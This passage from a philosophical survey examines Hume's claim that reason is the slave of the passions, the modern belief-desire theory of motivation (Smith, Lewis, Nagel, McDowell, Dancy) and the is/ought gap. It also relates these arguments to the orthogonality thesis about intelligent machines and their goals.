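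Hume concludes that reason cannot hold a passion back, because only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse. If reason could supply one, it could also move a person by itself when nothing opposed it, and he has just argued that it can't. When a man refuses a third slice of cake, another passion, such as the fear of being sick, must be resisting his greed. Hume then writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

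Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, grants that the argument is valid but objects that it begs the question. People who believe in practical reasoning, meaning reasoning that ends in a decision or an intention, will regard it as a third task of reason, and Hume does not say why he leaves it out. Examples like the toothache show that people often reason in the service of a desire they already have, which no rationalist denies, but they do not show that people never reason in any other way.

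### Passions as "original existences"

Hume's other argument starts from the claim that a passion is an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything. The idea of a horse represents a horse, and a belief about horses is false if horses are not as it represents them. Hume says that his anger no more refers to another object than does his being thirsty, or ill, or more than five feet tall. Reason deals with truth and falsehood, which consist in the agreement or disagreement of ideas with what they represent. Since a passion represents nothing, it cannot be true or false, and so it cannot conflict with reason.

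The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* calls this the Representation Argument and points out that, unlike the argument about the tasks of reason, it does not rest on observation of what moves people. According to the argument, reason can destroy an opinion by showing that it is false, but it cannot destroy a passion this way because a passion contains nothing for reason to assess.

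The comparison between anger and height is hard to accept, because people are angry with somebody about something, while a person's height isn't about anything. Annette Baier, a leading interpreter of Hume, called the passage "very silly", partly because Hume seems elsewhere to allow that passions have objects. Millgram answers that Hume understands these objects causally. On this view, pride is a distinctive feeling that causes a person to think about herself, and only the thought represents anything.

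Millgram also explains why Hume would have found this odd premise natural. Hume thought of ideas as something like mental pictures, which represent things by resembling them. Believing that there is a golden mountain and merely imagining one involve the same picture, so something other than its content must distinguish them. Writing "belief" across the top of the picture would only change it into a picture of a landscape with writing in the sky. Hume's solution was that beliefs are more vivid than imaginings. But vividness can't also distinguish desires from beliefs. More evidence for the golden mountain makes the belief in it more vivid, but no amount of vividness turns that belief into a wish for gold. Hume therefore had to distinguish desires from beliefs differently, and he did so by denying that desires represent anything.

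Hardly any philosopher still holds this theory of ideas. Millgram concludes that modern admirers of Hume cannot adopt arguments that depend on it. *Hume and instrumental reason* (1998), however, claims that the arguments can be restated using assumptions central to a modern conception of reason as a guide to means.

One way to recast the Representation Argument is to concede that desires have content and deny only that they are true or false. A gardener's wish for rain is about rain, but a dry week does not make it false. The modern theory of belief and desire develops this idea. The concession raises a problem, however, because desires with content can conflict. A man who wants to spend all of Christmas Day in Leeds and all of it in Lisbon cannot have both, and a critic might call that combination unreasonable even though neither wish is false. This would not show that either wish is unreasonable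 by itself, so it does little to weaken the claim about ends.

Hume's assumption that reason only discovers truth and falsehood is more vulnerable. Even if no passion can be true or false, reason might have other functions. Mason quotes John Broome, who thinks this assumption is the flaw in Hume's argument. A Kantian believes that reason also sets standards for choosing, which Hume's definition of reason rules out from the start.

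### Unreasonable passions and calm ones

People call fears and hopes unreasonable, and Hume allows this in two cases. A passion may rest on a false supposition, as when someone hears the cat and fears a burglar. Or a person may choose means that will not achieve her end because she is wrong about causes and effects, as when she waters a plastic plant to make it grow. Hume says that even in these cases, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. He also thinks that the passion gives way as soon as the mistake is corrected. If he longs for a fruit because he believes it tastes excellent, his longing stops when someone convinces him that it doesn't.

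A passion that involves neither mistake is not contrary to reason. Hume's famous example is a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Hume says it is also not contrary to reason for someone to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is his own lesser good to his greater. A trivial good may produce a stronger desire than a great one, which Hume compares to a one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds because of where it is placed.

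These preferences illustrate Hume's claim about ends in its most extreme form, which is that a man could have any of them without having made a mistake about anything. Hume is not recommending the preferences, which range from monstrously selfish to absurdly generous. He could still condemn the selfish man as vicious, because he thought that people recognize virtue through feelings of approval and disapproval, not through reason.

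Hume argues that people mistake calm passions for reason because neither usually produces much feeling. People know these passions more by their effects than by how they feel. His examples are benevolence, resentment, the love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. A student who stays in to revise while her friends go dancing may feel a strong desire to go and no desire to study. Her reason seems to have overruled her passion, which would count against Hume, but on his account a calm passion has prevailed over a violent one. People admire this as strength of mind, though Hume remarks that nobody shows it every time.

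This reply explains how Hume could be right, but the student's behaviour does not show that he is. A rationalist would explain her evening at the desk equally well by saying that she recognized a good reason to work and acted on it. If we detect calm passions mainly through what people do, observing their behaviour will not settle whether a passion or a judgement moved them. Hume prefers his own explanation because he believes he has already proved that reason cannot move anyone.

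### From motives to morality

Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (Treatise 3.1.1), turns his claim about motives against Clarke and other moral rationalists. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Morals excite passions, and they produce or prevent actions.
2. Reason alone can do neither.
3. Therefore the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason.

Hume supports the premise about morals by observing that people would not take such trouble to teach morality if it had no effect on conduct. He adds that experience shows people avoid some actions because they think them unjust and do others because they think them obligatory.

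A rationalist might answthat an action is wrong because of the false judgements that go with it. Hume returns to his example of the fruit. Someone who believes that a disagreeable fruit is delicious, and also chooses a bad way of reaching it, has made both of the errors that reasoning about action allows, but nobody would call him wicked. Also, if falsehood made conduct wrong, a mistake about an apple would be as bad as one about a kingdom. The rationalist also cannot appeal to a mistake about what is right, because there would already have to be a right and wrong for anyone to be mistaken about.

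William Wollaston, another rationalist of the period, held that actions assert things, and that wrong actions assert falsehoods. Hume imagines a passer-by who sees him through a window with his neighbour's wife and concludes that she is Hume's wife. The affair has caused a false belief, but Hume sees no reason to think that it is immoral because it tends to mislead people.

The strength of the main argument depends on what "reason alone" covers. If it means only the activity of reasoning, the argument may show that making a moral distinction is a different activity from comparing ideas. But the beliefs people reach, including beliefs about what is good, might still move them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hume does not think all beliefs come from reason alone, since some come directly from the senses. So even if moral judgements do not come from reason alone, they could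 still be beliefs.

If "reason alone" also covers the beliefs that reasoning produces, Hume's argument is hard to reconcile with other parts of the Treatise. In 1.3.10 he appears to state that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause passions. The longing for the fruit, for example, begins with the belief that the fruit is delicious. His theory of causation also implies that only experience can show what causes what, so he cannot establish by argument alone that no belief ever produces a motive.

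A defender could say that the belief about the fruit motivates the person only because they already have an appetite for pleasure. Hume's "general appetite to good" might be that appetite, since he usually means pleasure by "good" in these passages. This reading would bring him close to the modern claim about motivation, but it would not yet show that a belief about moral goodness needs a similar appetite in order to motivate, which the rationalist disputes.

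The argument also assumes that moral judgements move people without help from any further passion. If they needed help, they would motivate people no more than ordinary beliefs do, and reason might produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption controversial and says Hume offers no support for it. An amoralist, who judges that an act is wrong but does not care, would be a counterexample.

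Even if both premises are granted, the conclusion depends on the principle that what is inactive cannot produce anything active. A caterpillar cannot fly, but it turns into a moth that can. Similarly, reason might not produce action directly but might produce moral judgements that do. Hume could reply that reason would then still influence action indirectly. But if his premise about reason rules out even indirect influence, he already assumes that no motivating moral judgement comes from reason, and a rationalist has no grounds to accept that premise.

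Another of Hume's arguments in the same section avoids most of these problems and is closer to the separability claim. The rationalists held that right and wrong are the same for every rational being, including God, and influence every such being's will. Hume separates the two parts of this doctrine: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." To prove that morality is a law for every rational mind, the rationalist would have to show that perceiving it necessarily affects every well-disposed mind, however greatly those minds differ in other ways. That would be a causal connection. People can discover causal connections only through experience, and they have no experience of all possible minds.

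This argument leaves open whether beliefs can motivate. It would work even if every human being who understood morality acted on it, because Hume says that people should never extend a causal connection beyond their experience. For the same reason, it supports a weaker claim than the orthogonality thesis. Hume has shown that nobody can prove a priori that moral knowledge would move every mind, but he has not shown that some mind could have that knowledge and remain unmoved.

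The section ends with the paragraph on "is" and "ought" from which Hume's Law takes its name.

### Whether reason prescribes means

Suppose a man wants to catch the 8:10 train, knows he must leave the house by eight, and has no competing desire, but stays on the sofa. Many philosophers would call him irrational, but interpreters disagree about whether Hume would.

According to the instrumentalist reading, Hume thinks that reason requires people to take the means to their ends but places no requirements on the ends themselves. The man on the sofa violates this requirement. According to the sceptical reading, Hume thinks that reason requires nothing of anyone's conduct. The man can use reason to work out when to leave, but reason does not require him to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hume never says explicitly whether failing to take a known means is contrary to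 reason. Hume does discuss people who choose the wrong means, but they are mistaken about causes and effects, and the man on the sofa is not.

Jean Hampton defended the sceptical reading. Mason reports her conclusion that Hume's naturalism, his attempt to explain human beings as part of nature, leads him to give up the idea of practical reason altogether. Millgram reaches the same result from the structure of Hume's arguments. He says that if they are valid, they prove that no reasoning has a practical conclusion, including reasoning about means. If someone still wants to eat a persimmon after realizing that it is unripe and will taste chalky, Hume can call the desire unusual but not mistaken. Most people lose such a desire, and Millgram adds that evolution would favour creatures with this tendency, but the tendency is not part of being rational.

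Millgram thinks Hume's image of reason as a slave also fits this reading better. Slaves do not give orders to their masters, but reason would be giving orders to the passions if it could require a person who wants an end to want the means as well.

Instrumentalists often reply that Hume denies only that reason *alone* produces action, which leaves room for reasoning that starts from a desire. Millgram objects that this would make Hume's claim empty, because instrumentalists count desires among the premises of practical reasoning, and nearly all reasoning needs premises. Millgram takes Hume to mean that when reasoning has finished, a passion must still be added to its conclusion before anyone acts, and that adding it is not a further step of reasoning.

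Hume's remark about preferring one's lesser good is weaker evidence. Hampton took "greater good" to mean the means to what a person wants more. On that reading, Hume says outright that neglecting such means is not against reason. Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, calls this reading uncharitable because it makes Hume contradict himself about whether people can fail to take the means to their ends. He still agrees that Hume is a sceptic, because Hume says that no passion, volition or action can be contrary to reason, and Finlay thinks it clearly follows that failing to pursue one's ends cannot be either.

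Radcliffe (1997), in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*, defends the instrumentalist reading. She quotes a passage in which Hume says that people adapting means to ends "are guided by reason and design", and in the moral case she describes practical reasoning as beginning with one motivating feeling and ending in another. Kong (2013), in *Hume and practical reason*, also opposes the sceptics, arguing that if they were right, Hume could not justify part of his own political theory. Others, such as Nicholas Sturgeon, whom Millgram quotes, find it hard to believe that a philosopher of Hume's ability took scepticism seriously. Millgram replies that readers who correct a philosopher's strangest views on his behalf will never learn anything from them.

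The sceptical reading of the *Treatise* is better supported. Hume writes there that actions "cannot be reasonable or unreasonable", and he makes no exception for actions that defeat the agent's own purposes. The passage Radcliffe quotes is compatible with this, since reason can guide an agent without requiring her to act, as a map guides a traveller without requiring her to go anywhere. Hume may have changed his mind later. The Representation Argument does not appear in his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), and Millgram finds a distinctly instrumentalist argument in its first appendix. He connects the change with Hume's admission, at the end of the *Treatise*, that two ideas of the same thing can differ in more than vividness.

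Modern philosophers who call themselves Humeans are mostly instrumentalists, at least about what reason requires. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, acknowledges that their theories descend from Hume's views but are not his own, since Hume seems to have had no theory of practical rationality. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, doubts that instrumentalism is a stable position, because she thinks reason can require us to take the means to our ends only if it also bears on which ends we should have.

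Both readings support the claim about ends. If reason prescribes only means, it cannot condemn an ultimate end, and if it prescribes nothing, it cannot condemn one either. The readings give less support to the claim about motivation. On the instrumentalist reading, a desire for an end leads, through reasoning, to a desire for the means, so each new desire depends on an earlier one. This fits the claim but does not explain where the first desire came from, and a belief about pleasure might have produced it. On the sceptical reading, Hume is mainly concerned with what reason can justify, which leaves open what beliefs can cause. Millgram stresses that, for Hume, any sort of reasoning may affect what people do. Someone who infers from a friend's face that he is grieving may begin to grieve herself, through the mechanism Hume calls sympathy.

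### The analogy with the orthogonality thesis

Armstrong draws an analogy between Hume's thesis and the orthogonality thesis. In a draft of his paper, he says he is targeting the instinctive belief that a sufficiently smart AI would work out the right morality and everything would then be fine. Hume's distinction between knowing virtue and conforming the will to it applies to this belief, because even if the AI worked out the right morality, someone would still have to explain why it would act accordingly.

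The analogy is less exact in matching Hume's "reason" with "intelligence". On a sceptical reading of Hume, a machine could know every way of making paperclips, want paperclips above everything, and never make one, without any fault of reason. That machine would be ineffective at maximizing paperclips, whereas the agents that worry Armstrong reliably act on the means they discover. In the terms of the *Treatise*, this reliability depends on their passions as well as their reason.

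The claim about ends also does not imply that every end could belong to some intelligent agent. A preference might break no rule of reason and still be impossible for any mind to have, just as a grammatical sentence may describe something impossible. Hume's psychology gives some support to the stronger claim about agents. He traces the objects of pride and similar passions to instinct and the basic constitution of the human mind, which suggests that a mind with a different constitution could care about different things. But by his own principles, only experience could show what such a mind would want.

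Sympathy also shows how intelligence could affect goals without reason setting them. If Hume is right, people who become better at working out what others feel will tend to share more of those feelings, and so acquire new desires. Hume treats this as a fact about how human beings happen to work. A machine that read faces equally well but lacked sympathy could learn that the people it harmed were suffering without coming to care.

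## The modern theory that action needs belief and desire

Modern Humeans have mostly given up Hume's view that passions represent nothing, but they keep his conclusion that beliefs cannot move anyone by themselves. According to the Humean theory of motivation, every action needs both a belief and a distinct desire. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, calls this theory "pretty standard" in the philosophy of mind. Smith published his main argument for it in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), where he distinguishes beliefs from desires by their direction of fit.

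### Smith's argument from direction of fit

The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys coffee when his list has "tea" on it, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys coffee and the detective writes "tea", the mistake is in the record. The list and the record may contain the same words, but the shopping should fit the list, whereas the record should fit the shopping. Desires resemble the list because the world is supposed to fit them, and beliefs resemble the record because they are supposed to fit the world.

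Smith replaces this metaphor with a description of what each state does. A belief that something is true tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, whereas a desire for it to be true tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to make it true. For example, a man who believes the window is shut stops believing it when he sees the curtains blowing. If he wants the window shut, he still wants that after seeing the curtains, and he gets up to close it.

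The argument concerns motivating reasons, the psychological states that explain why a person acted, whether or not they justify the action. A poisoner's wish to inherit is a motivating reason. Smith argues in three steps:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.

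It follows that anyone with a motivating reason has a desire. They also need a belief to connect that desire with a particular action. In Smith's full statement, a person's motivating reason to do one thing consists of a desire to do another and a belief that by doing the first she would do the second. The man gets up because he wants to stop the draught and believes that shutting the window would stop it.

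Mark Platts had posed a dilemma for claims of this kind. If a desire is something a person feels, the claim looks false, since people fill in tax returns without craving to. If "desire" is just a name for whatever moves people, the claim is true but trivial. Smith responds that a desire is a set of dispositions, which a person can have without feeling anything. Lewis made a similar point with an example about hiring a philosopher. You would much rather have the pleasant Neiss as a colleague than the disagreeable Meane, but you vote for Meane because you believe he is slightly better at philosophy. Lewis answers the objection that a belief has overcome your desires by distinguishing warm desires from cold ones. He says your cold desire to hire the best candidate moved you, and Hume would similarly have credited a calm passion.

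The charge of triviality is harder to answer. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that hopes and wishes also have the direction of fit of a desire. Smith uses a broader term, "pro-attitude", for all such states, but the notes warn that if anything that gets someone to act counts as a desire, then every action trivially involves a desire. Smith's theory avoids this problem only if no belief could have the same dispositions as a desire. His opponents think that some beliefs do, and he assumes in his third step that they are wrong. His argument also does not settle where the desire came from, since a desire that arose from reasoning has the same direction of fit as thirst.

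### Lewis's argument against treating desires as beliefs about the good

David Lewis tried to refute one version of the opposing view with mathematics. In "Desire as Belief" (1988) and a simpler sequel of 1996, he considered the proposal that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it would be good. Decision theory supplies numbers for both sides of the comparison. Let C be a person's credence, her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and let V be the value she places on something's being true, on the same scale. For any proposition A, Lewis writes A° for the proposition that A would be good. The desire-as-belief thesis is then

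V(A) = C(A°).

Lewis also assumes that learning that A is true does not change the value of A. This assumption, called Invariance, follows from how he measures value. The value of A is the average value of the different ways A might come true, weighted by how likely a person thinks each is, supposing A is true. Williams (2010) explains in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that learning A does not change this average, because the weights are already based on the supposition that A is true and Lewis holds fixed how much the person likes each complete possibility.

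These two assumptions together require A and A° to be independent. After someone learns A, her new credence in A° is her old credence in A° given A, written C(A° | A). By the desire-as-belief thesis, this is now the value of A. By Invariance, the value of A is still what it was, which was C(A°). So

C(A° | A) = C(A°).

On this view, learning that A is true can never give a rational person evidence about whether A is good. But even if A's truth and its goodness are independent at first, ordinary learning can make them dependent.

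Suppose a woman hears that her council may plant lime trees in the square. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the council will plant them and a 50 percent chance that doing so would be good, and she treats the two questions as independent. A friend who has read the council's papers then tells her that the council will plant the limes, or that planting them would be good, or both. Following the standard rule for updating credences, she drops the possibility that neither is true and scales up the others in proportion.

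| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Limes planted, planting good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Limes planted, planting not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No limes planted, planting good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No limes planted, planting not good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that planting would be good is now 2/3, so according to the desire-as-belief thesis the value she places on it is also 2/3. But her credence that it is good given that the council plants the limes is only 1/2. If she then learns that the council will plant them, the thesis requires the value to drop to 1/2, but Invariance requires it to stay at 2/3.

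Lewis thought it more reasonable to give up the thesis than the rule for updating. Hájek and Pettit (2004) observe in *Desire Beyond Belief* that such updates can drive the two numbers far apart in either direction, so loosening the thesis to say that desire is only roughly equal to belief in goodness, or only proportional to it, would not avoid the problem.

### Replies to Lewis

The woman's evidence is unusual because it mixes a fact about the council with a claim about what is good. Williams doubts that every such mixture could coherently be learned on its own. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) builds a model in which each possible world has two parts, one for the plain facts and one for what is good. It applies the desire-as-belief thesis only to factual propositions and lets people regard the two parts as independent. If people then learn only plain facts, such as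 that the council has ordered forty limes, their views about goodness do not change, and the thesis and Invariance both hold.

But people do learn things that bear on both parts. If the woman trusts the council's judgement, learning that it will plant limes gives her evidence that limes are a good idea. Bradley and List accept this but reply that Invariance is then implausible, since her view of the limes could well change when she learns they are coming. They conclude that three claims cannot all be true: that desire always matches belief in goodness, that learning A never changes the desire for A, and that A is sometimes evidence about whether A is good. Lewis rejects the first, but a defender of desire as belief can reject one of the others.

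Huw Price kept Invariance and changed the thesis instead. In *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989) he proposed that the value of A equals the credence that A is good *given* A, which in the example is 1/2 before the friend speaks, 1/2 afterwards, and 1/2 once the limes are certain. Lewis did not claim to refute this. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs his answer. Lewis argued that Price's formula amounts to

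V(A) = C(G | A),

where G is a single proposition, the same for everyone, that something objectively good happens. Rational people with the same credences would then have the same desires. Lewis called this anti-Humean "but not the right form of anti-Humeanism", because he was looking for a view that allows equally rational and equally well-informed people to want different things. Campbell thinks that such a view can use a similar formula, provided that G may be a different proposition for different people.

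The view that Lewis left standing matters more to the separability claim than the one he attacked. On that view, every rational agent desires things only so far as they are likely to be objectively good, so no rational agent could care only about paperclips. Because Bostrom separates intelligence from rationality, he could still allow for a superb planner that cared only about paperclips. Lewis's calculation doesn't count against the view he left standing, but Campbell suggests that Lewis left it alone because he thought it had no real chance of being true.

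In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), John Broome lets goodness come in degrees and argues that a rational person desires something to a degree equal to its expected goodness. This is the rule for expected utility with degrees of goodness in place of utilities, so it is consistent with decision theory. Broome recommends it to both Humeans and anti-Humeans. They can both accept it while disagreeing about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good an outcome is, so the rule does not help to decide between them. Williams adds that it links motivation only to beliefs about how good complete outcomes would be, while many anti-Humeans also want to explain how the plain belief that giving to charity is good could move someone.

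Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, offer anti-Humeans three replies to Lewis's refutation. They could say that it applies only to impossibly idealised reasoners, or that decision theory cannot express their view. Or they could adopt causal decision theory, which measures the value of an action by what it would bring about rather than by what the news of it indicates. Suppose a woman hears that her uncle has made a will. This is bad news because people often make wills when they are ill, even though making a will does not cause illness. By the causal measure, the value of his making a will may fall when she learns that he has made one, because she now thinks it more likely that he is ill. Invariance then fails, and so does Lewis's argument, which depends on it.

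Williams tries to restore the argument by considering people who already know how outcomes depend on actions. If the woman knew whether her uncle was ill, the causal measure and Lewis's measure would agree, and the contradiction would return. One formulation of causal decision theory avoids the contradiction, but Williams thinks it has other faults.

In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) reject Invariance even for Lewis's own kind of decision theory, which he took from Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey gave the value zero to a proposition that is true whatever happens, because learning it is no news. If a patient thinks a good test result as likely as a bad one, she might value the good result at +10 and the bad one at −10. When her probability for the good result rises to 0.9, these values become +2 and −18, because their probability-weighted average must stay at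 zero. As the good result becomes certain, its value falls to zero. Jeffrey concluded that nobody can desire what she already believes to be true.

However, the patient prefers the good result by 20 points throughout, and only the zero has moved. Stefánsson and Bradley accept that the ranking of outcomes need not change when the numbers do. If the zero is kept fixed, as in Lewis's calculation, Invariance holds again and the contradiction returns. Their reply therefore depends on treating desire as a measure of how welcome a piece of news would be.

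They also have a simpler objection to the desire-as-belief thesis that does not rely on Invariance. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat, and your credence that it would be good to save Ann is 0.95. The thesis then sets the value of saving her at 0.95. The value of saving both cannot be higher than 1, because no credence can. Saving Bob as well would therefore add at most 0.05, but most people would think it about twice as good to save both. The example also defeats the version of the thesis that uses causal decision theory. A thesis that allows many degrees of goodness can avoid the objection. Stefánsson and Bradley think that such a thesis is consistent if what "good to degree 7" picks out can change as a person's attitudes change.

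Hájek and Pettit had earlier argued for a similar escape. Suppose that "planting limes is good" means "I approve of planting limes". The woman's approval may change when her credences do, so the sentence may express different propositions before and after she hears from her friend, and Lewis's calculation cannot begin. Lewis objected that this is too easy, because without limits on which proposition counts as A°, one can nearly always find some proposition whose credence happens to match the desire. Hájek and Pettit answer that established ethical theories supply limits, for example the theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences according to the agent's own expectations.

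The calculation and the boat example still rule out the simple thesis that for everything a person might desire there is one fixed proposition, "this is good", and her credence in it equals the strength of her desire whatever she learns. They do not rule out the view that beliefs about goodness cause desires, or that a rational person's desires follow her estimates of how good things would be. Smith himself wrote in 1994 that a Humean need not deny that reason requires people with certain beliefs to have certain desires. So even if the desire-as-belief thesis were a correct rule of rationality, Humeanism could still be true as a theory of what moves people.

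### Desires that follow from reasons

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that whoever acts intentionally has a desire, but denied that the explanation of the action always starts with that desire. Some desires, like hunger, simply come over people. Others are motivated desires, which people form by recognizing a reason. For example, a woman who dislikes paperwork realizes that she will need a passport in June, so she fills in the form. She wants to fill it in, but on Nagel's account she wants to because she has seen that her future need gives her a reason now. Saying that she has this desire only reports that the reason has moved her.

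Smith can accept motivated desires, because his argument is about what a motivating reason consists of. The desire to complete the form is part of her motivating reason, however she came to have it.

Neil Sinhababu cannot accept motivated desires in Nagel's sense, because he defends a stronger version of the Humean theory. He agrees with Smith that action requires a desire, and adds that reasoning can change what a person desires only if a desire is already among the premises. The passport case is easy for him, since the woman presumably wants to go abroad. Stephen Darwall's story of Roberta is harder. Roberta has led a sheltered life, and when she sees a film about the suffering of textile workers, she is shocked and decides to support a boycott. Darwall thinks that her decision need not follow from any earlier desire.

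Sinhababu suggests that Roberta already wanted other people not to suffer, though little in her life had brought this out. He argues that desires not only cause actions but also direct attention, make people pleased or upset at the thought of what they want, and grow stronger when something represents their object vividly. Roberta's distress at the film, and the effect of seeing the workers rather than reading statistics about them, are what one would expect if the film had strengthened an existing desire. A belief alone that she had a reason to help would not explain them as well.

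This is better evidence than the fact that she acted, but it does not rule out Nagel's account, because recognizing a reason might create a desire with all these features. Sinhababu appeals to simplicity. Everyone agrees that people have desires which vivid images strengthen, so he sees no need to suppose that beliefs can also create desires unaided. Such an argument can show which account of human beings is more likely, but it could not show that beliefs never create desires in any possible mind.

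### The virtuous person and mixed states

John McDowell thinks the Humean theory misdescribes good people. Suppose a kind woman at a party notices a shy newcomer standing alone and goes over to him. According to McDowell, the way she sees the situation is enough to explain what she does. The pleasure of staying with her friends no longer counts as a reason for her, so she does not weigh it against his discomfort. Another guest may say he also sees that the newcomer is lonely, yet stay where he is. McDowell would deny that this guest sees the situation as she does. If so, nobody could fully share her view of it without being moved to help.

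Smith replies that people can lose a motive while keeping the belief that went with it. After a bereavement, the same woman might notice another lonely guest and judge just as firmly that she should go over, yet be unable to care. McDowell can answer that grief has clouded her view of the guest. Grief can do this, but unless there is some sign of it besides her failure to go over, the answer just protects the theory from counterexamples.

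On one reading of McDowell, the kind woman's perception is both a belief and a desire. J. E. J. Altham called such mixed states "besires". In 1987 Smith argued that the idea was "plain incoherent", because contrary evidence tends to make a belief disappear while the corresponding desire persists, and a single state cannot both disappear and persist. But the objection works only if the belief and the desire have the same content. The kind woman's supposed besire would be a belief that she should talk to the newcomer and a desire to talk to him. Seeing that she is not yet talking to him gives her no reason to stop believing that she should, so the state can persist and move her to cross the room.

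Smith recognized this in *The Moral Problem* and relied instead on cases like the bereavement, which suggest that the belief and the desire are two states and that one can exist without the other. Lewis rejected besires for another reason. Hájek and Pettit report that he regarded a state that was "at once" a belief and a desire as just another description of what he was arguing against. However, his calculation applies to such states only if their strength as desires must equal their strength as beliefs, as the simple thesis requires. A defender of besires can accept that the kind woman could be certain that she should go over and only mildly inclined to do it.

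Jonathan Dancy's pure cognitivism denies that desires are a separate source of motivation. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) he proposed that two beliefs move a person to act, one about how things are and one about how they would be if she succeeded. Suppose a woman believes that rain is coming through her neighbour's roof and that a tarpaulin would keep it out. Together these beliefs move her to climb a ladder and cover the roof. Dancy agrees that she wants to help, but he thinks that wanting to help is the state of being moved by the two beliefs, not part of what moves her.

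Dancy also has an answer to the problem of depression. He argues that a belief can be enough to move someone on one occasion without moving everyone who has it on every occasion. A depressed woman might have the same two beliefs and stay indoors. The Humean will say that the difference is a desire she had last week and has now lost. Dancy thinks the absence of depression only allows the beliefs to move someone, as the presence of oxygen allows striking a match to light it.

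The woman's behaviour alone cannot settle this dispute, because both sides agree about when she climbs the ladder. By Smith's definition, whatever disposes her to help is a desire, so he can say that the two weeks differ in what she desires. Dancy can accept that she has this disposition but deny that it is part of her motive. Sinhababu's wider account of desire lets the Humean cite more evidence. If the woman who helps also keeps thinking about the roof, worries when the forecast is bad and is glad when the tarpaulin holds, a single desire explains all of it. Dancy would have to explain why two beliefs about a roof have these effects in one person and not in another.

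### What the theory adds to the separability claim

The claim about motivation is that action needs a desire and that no belief produces this desire by itself. Smith's argument from direction of fit supports only the first part. In the earlier example, a machine that counts grains of sand learns that its digging kills crabs. If Smith is right, the machine will not stop unless it has some desire that stopping would serve. But his argument does not rule out that it could acquire that desire by thinking about the crabs.

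Sinhababu's principle that reasoning needs a desire among its premises would close this gap, but his evidence comes from human psychology. An engineer might write a program that adopts a new goal whenever it concludes that something is good. A Humean could reply that the program had a standing desire to bring about whatever is good, and that its reasoning started from that desire. This reply saves the principle but makes it less useful for showing that knowledge won't change a machine's goals, because a machine with that desire would change its goals as its moral knowledge grew.

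Hume's denial of necessary connections between distinct things supports the separability claim more directly. Hájek and Pettit say he applied it to the mind, so that no belief requires any particular desire, even in a perfectly rational agent. If so, an agent could hold any belief about what is good without being moved by it. Smith might call such an agent irrational, but it could still plan well.

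The cases Smith uses to separate belief from motive are less helpful here. The separability claim is about agents that pursue bad or pointless aims with great skill, but people who are depressed or grieving often lose interest in most of their other aims.

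## The gap between "is" and "ought"

In the paragraph that closes *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume considers whether anyone could deduce moral conclusions from non-moral truths. He says that every moral system he has met begins with the existence of God or with observations about human affairs, then moves without warning from "is" to "ought". Because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he argues, writers who make this move must explain how they can deduce it from entirely different relations, which "seems altogether inconceivable". Hume thinks that attention to this small point would overturn all the common systems of morality.

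On the usual reading, Hume means that no such deduction is valid. In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, Pigden (1989) supports this reading by noting that the logic Hume learnt dealt largely with syllogisms, such as "All whales are mammals, and all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air". Every term in the conclusion of a valid syllogism already appears in the premises, so premises without an "ought" cannot lead to a conclusion with one. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden adds that Colin Drummond, who taught Hume logic at Edinburgh, told his students that a valid conclusion contains no new matter.

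On another reading, Hume is asking for an explanation of the step from "is" to "ought", which he goes on to supply. He argues in the next section of the *Treatise* that moral distinctions come from feelings of approval and disapproval. He defines virtue as any quality that gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and he observes that people who take an impartial view approve of keeping promises and feel displeasure when someone breaks one. From these feelings and his definitions, he later concludes that people ought to keep their promises.

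Pigden reconciles the two readings. He thinks Hume denied that we can derive an "ought" from an "is" by logic alone, but believed that we can do so by logic together with a definition of virtue. Pigden rejects the definition, because well-informed and impartial people could conceivably approve of something that is not a virtue.

In the 1950s and 1960s, Hare and others found in Hume's paragraph the further doctrine that value judgements are not statements at all. The history counts against this reading. Pigden points out that the rationalist Ralph Cudworth had made the same point about deduction before Hume, and that Thomas Reid readily accepted it after him. Both men thought that moral judgements state truths.

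### Prior's counterexample

The logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's Law in a 1949 book and rejected it in a 1960 article. His best-known counterexample uses two arguments. The first goes from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England to the conclusion that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. This is valid because an "either-or" sentence is true whenever one of its parts is true. The second argument takes that either-or sentence as a premise and adds that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. Together these entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

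Both arguments are valid, so Hume's Law fails whether or not the either–or sentence is a moral sentence. If it is, the first argument reaches a moral conclusion from a plain fact about tea. If it isn't, the second argument reaches a plainly moral conclusion without any moral premise.

No one could use this trick to learn what to do, because a person who accepts the either–or sentence only because tea-drinking is common cannot also assume that it isn't. But Hume's Law was supposed to be a law of logic, and a law of logic should have no exceptions, even ones with no practical use.

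### Pigden's repair

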